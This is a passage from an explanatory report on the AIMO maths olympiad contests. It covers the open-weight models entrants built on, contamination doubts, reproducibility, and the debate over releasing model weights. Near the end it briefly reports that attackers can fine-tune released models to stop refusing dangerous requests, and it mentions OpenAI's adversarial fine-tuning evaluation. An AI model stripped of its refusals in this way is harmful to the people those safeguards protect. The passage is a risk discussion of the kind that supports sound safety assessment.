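| 14B | 65.8% | 76.3% | 10.5 points |
| 32B | 66.9% | 76.5% | 9.6 points |

The smallest model gained the most, and it overtook DeepSeek's 7B distillation. However, NVIDIA's training differed in more than the amount of data. It ran for at least six passes instead of two or three, used only mathematics, and had QwQ-32B as a second teacher. NVIDIA's larger models came closer to R1, but none passed R1's 79.1% on this test. The 14B model did beat R1 on HMMT, by 58.6% to 53.0%, when it used Python, which R1 could not use.

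The contest model better shows what NVIDIA's work added in AIMO 2. It scored 73.7% on AIME 2024, 7.9 points above DeepSeek's 14B distillation, and led it by 10.4 points on HMMT.

### The runner-up and the standings

The second-placed team, imagination-research, came from Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research. The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, according to its model card, *Deepseek-14b-sft-dpo4*. They fine-tuned it for eight passes on two public sets of reasoning solutions, one of which was the set behind LIMO-Qwen-32B. This improved accuracy but made the solutions longer. They then ran four passes of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

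The team led the public leaderboard with 34 problems and solved 31 on the private one. The model card reports 34 and 29 for the version compressed to 4 bits. The 29 may come from a different run, since the same program could score differently each time.

The top five private scores were 34, 31, 30, 29 and 29. Numina had won AIMO 1 with 29, but on easier problems. NVIDIA's scores varied so much between submissions that second to fifth place could easily have come out in another order. imagination-research came within three problems of the winner without building a dataset of millions of solutions, because DeepSeek had already done that part of the work.

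### Had Qwen2.5 seen the test problems?

Most of these comparisons use public tests, and two studies from 2025 raised the concern that Qwen2.5 may have been trained on some of the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave Qwen2.5 models only the first part of problems from MATH. The models could often complete the wording and give the right answer, but they could not do this with problems published after their release. *Spurious Rewards* found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math's MATH scores even when the rewards were random, while Llama models mostly did not benefit. This is weaker evidence of memorization, because random rewards might also bring out useful behavior learned in pretraining, such as reasoning in code.

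Alibaba did try to remove test problems. Yang and colleagues searched their mathematical pretraining text for runs of 13 words that also appeared in benchmarks such as MATH, and checked the fine-tuning data against a longer list that included AIME 2024. They also removed near-copies, such as a training problem that asked for the remainder when 1 + 2 + ... + 10 is divided by 8, because a test problem asked for the remainder when the same sum is divided by 9. But like DeepSeekMath's filter, this one can miss a paraphrase, and it covered only the additional mathematical training, not the general pretraining of Qwen2.5 that came before it. Guo and colleagues admit that their filter for R1 can also miss paraphrases.

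The AIMO results are much harder to explain by memorization. The organisers used newly written problems that had never appeared online, so neither Qwen2.5 nor R1 could have memorized them. NVIDIA's 68% on the private set is also in line with the contest model's voting scores on recent public tests, 73.3% on AIME 2025 and 64.8% on HMMT.

Estimates of how much each stage of training contributed still come from public tests, so new problems don't settle the question. The 2025 AIME offers a partial check because it took place after the release of Qwen2.5 and R1. NVIDIA's 1.5B model scored 49.5% on it and DeepSeek's distillation 21.4%, a ratio of 2.3, the same as on AIME 2024. NVIDIA's advantage therefore probably doesn't come from Qwen2.5 having memorized the older exam. However, NVIDIA's training data could still include problems from the 2025 exam, because NVIDIA collected its forum problems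 around the same time and relied on a model to filter out matches.

A new problem can also closely resemble an old one. A model that has trained on hundreds of thousands of competition problems may recognize the type and reuse a known method, as many human contestants do. The private score doesn't show whether a model did this or worked out a new approach, because Kaggle checked only the final number.

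## What the dependence means for openness and the spread of reasoning ability

By the time AIMO 3 opened in late 2025, many entrants had switched to an American model. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version that August, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model barely fit on Kaggle's H100, and a team could get most of the way up the leaderboard by running it unchanged. Scores had reached 38 out of 50 by 1 December, according to a forum post by Deleted User 968128 (2025), *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*. The top score in Nitarach's April 2026 paper is 46, apparently from the public leaderboard.

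### What AIMO 3 teams added to gpt-oss-120b

Nitarach ran several open-weight models with much the same program. All the models in the table are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Attempts per problem | Score out of 50 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | 8 | 39.3 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion (3.6 billion) | 8 | 31.0 | 3 |
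| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion (3.6 billion) | 32 | 26 | 1 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B (NVIDIA) | 120 billion (12 billion) | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 35 billion (3 billion) | 16 | 23 | 1 |

These scores are not a ranking of American and Chinese laboratories. The Qwen model is less than a third the size of gpt-oss-120b, and its score of 23 may be well below what it can do, because the program crashed when Nitarach tried to turn on its thinking mode. Nemotron got only three attempts per problem. Nitarach attributes Qwen's low score to its using fewer parameters per token, but that can't be the whole explanation, since gpt-oss-20b uses only slightly more and scored 31, while Nemotron uses four times as many as Qwen and also scored 23.

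Changing the prompt made no reliable difference. Nitarach told some or all of the eight attempts to start with small cases, work backwards, or classify the problem first, hoping they would make different mistakes. Most of these versions scored between 36 and 40. A version that told every attempt to write code first scored 41, but two repeats scored 38 and 34. The 21 runs with the original prompt ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. These experiments therefore rule out a large gain from prompting but could easily have missed a gain of one point.

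Fine-tuning did not help much either. Yoshihara (2026), in *SOTAのさらに先へ* (roughly, "Beyond the State of the Art"), describes how a team from the Japanese company Sakana AI trained gpt-oss-120b on 22,287 solutions. The solutions came from four open-weight Chinese models (Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5), so an American model was now being trained on the output of Chinese ones. On the team's own test of 285 problems, accuracy when voting over eight attempts rose from 77.9% to 78.6%, or about two more problems. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 92.3% to 90.9%. By comparison, Numina's training had raised its public score from 8 to 29. Nakago, a member of the Sakana team, found that models of about 20 billion parameters were easy to improve with existing public datasets, while models above 100 billion were very difficult to improve.

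The team finished with 43 on the public leaderboard and 41.5 on the private one, where a half point was possible because Kaggle ran each final entry twice and averaged the scores. The private results reshuffled the standings greatly, and Nakago thinks luck was a large part of this. A program that takes risks with how long it spends on each problem scores lower on average but occasionally scores very high. Nakago estimates that if 200 teams submit such a program, about four of them reach 45, while a steadier program with a better average almost never does.

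*Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), reports over 4,000 teams and names Shuhei Kobayakawa as the author of the third-best solution. Neither NII nor the two Sakana talks identify the winners' models. The natural guess is gpt-oss-120b, because Nitarach ran that model by adapting a program from the entrant behind the best-scoring public notebook. If that guess is right, the gaps between the top teams are weak evidence of who improved the model most.

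gpt-oss-120b could solve more problems than any team's program did. When the organisers gave it 20 attempts at each of the 50 private problems, at least one attempt was right on about 45.5 of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 48. With 100 attempts, the figure was about 49. Nitarach compares the 45.5 with a best score of 42 and calls the gap six points, but it is 3.5. The gap is about six points only when measured from the average score of 39.3. Nitarach blames majority voting for the whole gap, but the 42 seems to come from the public problems and from eight attempts, so some of the difference may be due to different problems and fewer attempts. Still, teams clearly had the most left to gain from choosing better among answers. Yoshihara's team estimated that GenSelect, from NVIDIA's AIMO 2 work, could add 8 points on their tests, but left it out because its results varied too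 much.

### What other people can reproduce

The starting models changed from round to round, but their developers withheld the same things each time. The table includes OLMo 3 for comparison.

| Model | Licence | Weights | Training data | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek's own, which allows commercial use but forbids certain uses | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No | No |
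| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No | No |
| OLMo 3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are ordinary software licences that let anyone use, change and share a model. DeepSeek also explicitly allowed people to use R1's output to train other models, as NVIDIA then did.

The released weights and data are enough for many purposes. Anyone can download Qwen2.5-14B, train it on the solutions NVIDIA published, and check whether the result is as good as NVIDIA reported. Other developers have built on the winners' releases. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math partly on Numina's problems, and more than 40% of Sakana's training solutions were for problems from an NVIDIA collection. Sakana then released its own model and data.

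Published weights also let outsiders test a model directly, which they cannot do if they can only query it over the internet. Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* offered researchers the best AIMO 3 systems in ready-to-run form, with up to 128 H200 GPUs to study them on. Contestants had to distinguish models that solve a problem robustly from models that rely on a spurious pattern. The organisers had confirmed which were which by changing the problem and checking the models' answers. They also now require training reports from AIMO winners.

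Most of the ability may come from the open-weight model's original training, which nobody can reproduce. In AIMO 3, an unmodified model scored around 39. Even if a team publishes everything it did to gpt-oss-120b, outsiders still can't find out why the model is good at olympiad problems or which ones it saw in training. Doubts about whether Qwen2.5 had memorized MATH are also hard to settle because outsiders can't check its training data.

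Entrants also depend on models that few companies can afford to train, and any of those companies could keep its next one private. No single company has been indispensable, since entrants switched easily between rounds from DeepSeek's models to Alibaba's to OpenAI's. Companies also can't take back the models they have already released, so entrants could keep using those.

### The fully open contest

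In June 2026, AIMO Prize launched a proof-writing contest that allows only base models from three fully open families: Ai2's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions. The contest has six IMO-style problems, and experts grade the proofs, so a correct answer alone is no longer enough.

A model built from a fully open one is not necessarily fully open itself. FM-Pochi-32B started from OLMo 3.1 but learned to write proofs from a teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose training data DeepSeek has not published. Searching OLMo's training documents might not reveal where one of FM-Pochi-32B's ideas came from, because the idea might have come from the teacher. To close this gap, the organisers would have to restrict teacher models as well, which would probably make the student models worse.

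### How far the ability has spread

How far open models trail closed ones depends heavily on the task. In March 2025, OpenAI and the AIMO organisers tested o3-preview, an early version of the closed reasoning model o3, on the 50 public problems from AIMO 2. AIMO Prize published the comparison that September as *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*. o3-preview scored between 43 and 47, while the two best open entries scored 35 each, even though they ran on eight H100s instead of the four much weaker L4s they had on Kaggle.

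The gap was far larger on research mathematics in October 2026. First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, gave five AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and about 30 experts graded the anonymized proofs. Only one system, Humanize, was built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026).

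| System | Underlying model | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several closed models, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

The reviewers generally found Humanize less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, so on this kind of work it was about ten months or more behind. First Proof contrasts this with a lag of roughly four months that the research group Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May 2026.

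One system on ten problems is a small sample. If the problems are independent, a system that solves a quarter of them on average would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. Software that calls a model many times can also help or hurt its results, so some of the failure may be due to Humanize rather than Kimi K3. But neither point comes close to explaining a difference of seven or nine problems. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

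Skill at olympiad mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at other puzzles. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) gave models new problems from a linguistics olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. The jury that graded the human contestants gave closed models medal-level scores. The two entries that had to run on limited hardware scored in the bottom 5% of contestants. Even a combination of mid-size open models that always used the best of their answers fell well short of the closed ones.

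Open models have done much better at the IMO itself. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu got a perfect 42 points in July 2026. An openly released NVIDIA system scored 30, just above the gold cutoff of 29.

### NVIDIA's olympiad system and the Grand Prize

By then, NVIDIA no longer needed a Chinese starting model and used its own 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra for the new system. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system still learned from Chinese models. The team made two specialist versions of Nemotron. For the first, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt 15,879 hard proof problems and revise its failures up to three times. The attempts, revisions and assessments of the proofs made up a training set of 414,890 examples.

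The team trained the second specialist with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. It picked problems that Nemotron solved in one to three of four attempts, using another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, to judge the proofs. The rewards largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek published in November 2025. DeepSeek thus supplied example proofs, a judge and a training method, but no parameters.

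At the IMO, the original Nemotron and the two specialists worked together:

1. The three models wrote 384 proofs of a problem between them.
2. The two specialists judged each proof 16 times in all, and the program accepted it only if every judgment called it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passed, the models revised up to 16 of the best ones in light of the criticisms. The program repeated this for up to eight rounds in total.
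4. All three models then graded the finalists, and the program submitted the one with the highest average.

Official IMO graders gave the proofs full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The models had scored the same proofs higher, at about 32 points, because they gave too much credit on the two hardest problems.

Moshkov and colleagues published both specialists, their training data, the code and the submitted proofs. A publicly shared model with a gold-medal score seems to be what the AIMO Prize was created to produce, but the Grand Prize appears to be unclaimed. Officially entering the IMO does not automatically count as entering an approved competition, which the Grand Prize requires. It also isn't clear how the fund's public sharing protocol would apply to a model trained on another company's outputs.

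### Should companies keep releasing such models?

NVIDIA's main argument for its release is that others can reproduce and extend the work. Repeating the competition run, which took about 4,800 GPU-hours, would require a lot of hardware, but others can study the proofs and reuse the training data without it.

Low cost is another argument for open models. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash also scored 30 on the 2026 IMO problems, for roughly 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost. This was a software company's own test, not an official entry. The gold cutoff was 29, so a grading error as large as the one NVIDIA's models made would be enough to drop it below gold. Open models are also not always cheaper, as the Kimi K3 system's bill in First Proof's test shows.

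The main argument against release is that a developer cannot recall the weights. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss that once the weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and OpenAI can neither add safeguards nor withdraw access. Guo and colleagues also warn that further fine-tuning could undo DeepSeek-R1's safety training. An olympiad solver is not dangerous in itself, but gpt-oss-120b and R1 are general models that can also reason about biology or computer security.

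OpenAI tried to measure the danger before release by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in those two fields. The fine-tuned model stayed below the level the company classes as high risk. This is useful evidence about the training methods and data available in mid-2025, but not about later ones. When Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B in September 2024, it could not have tested the effect of training the model on R1's solutions, because R1 did not exist yet. Seven months later, a version trained on those solutions won AIMO 2. Sakana's small gains on gpt-oss-120b show that better teachers don't always make such a difference, but a developer can't know in advance whether they will.
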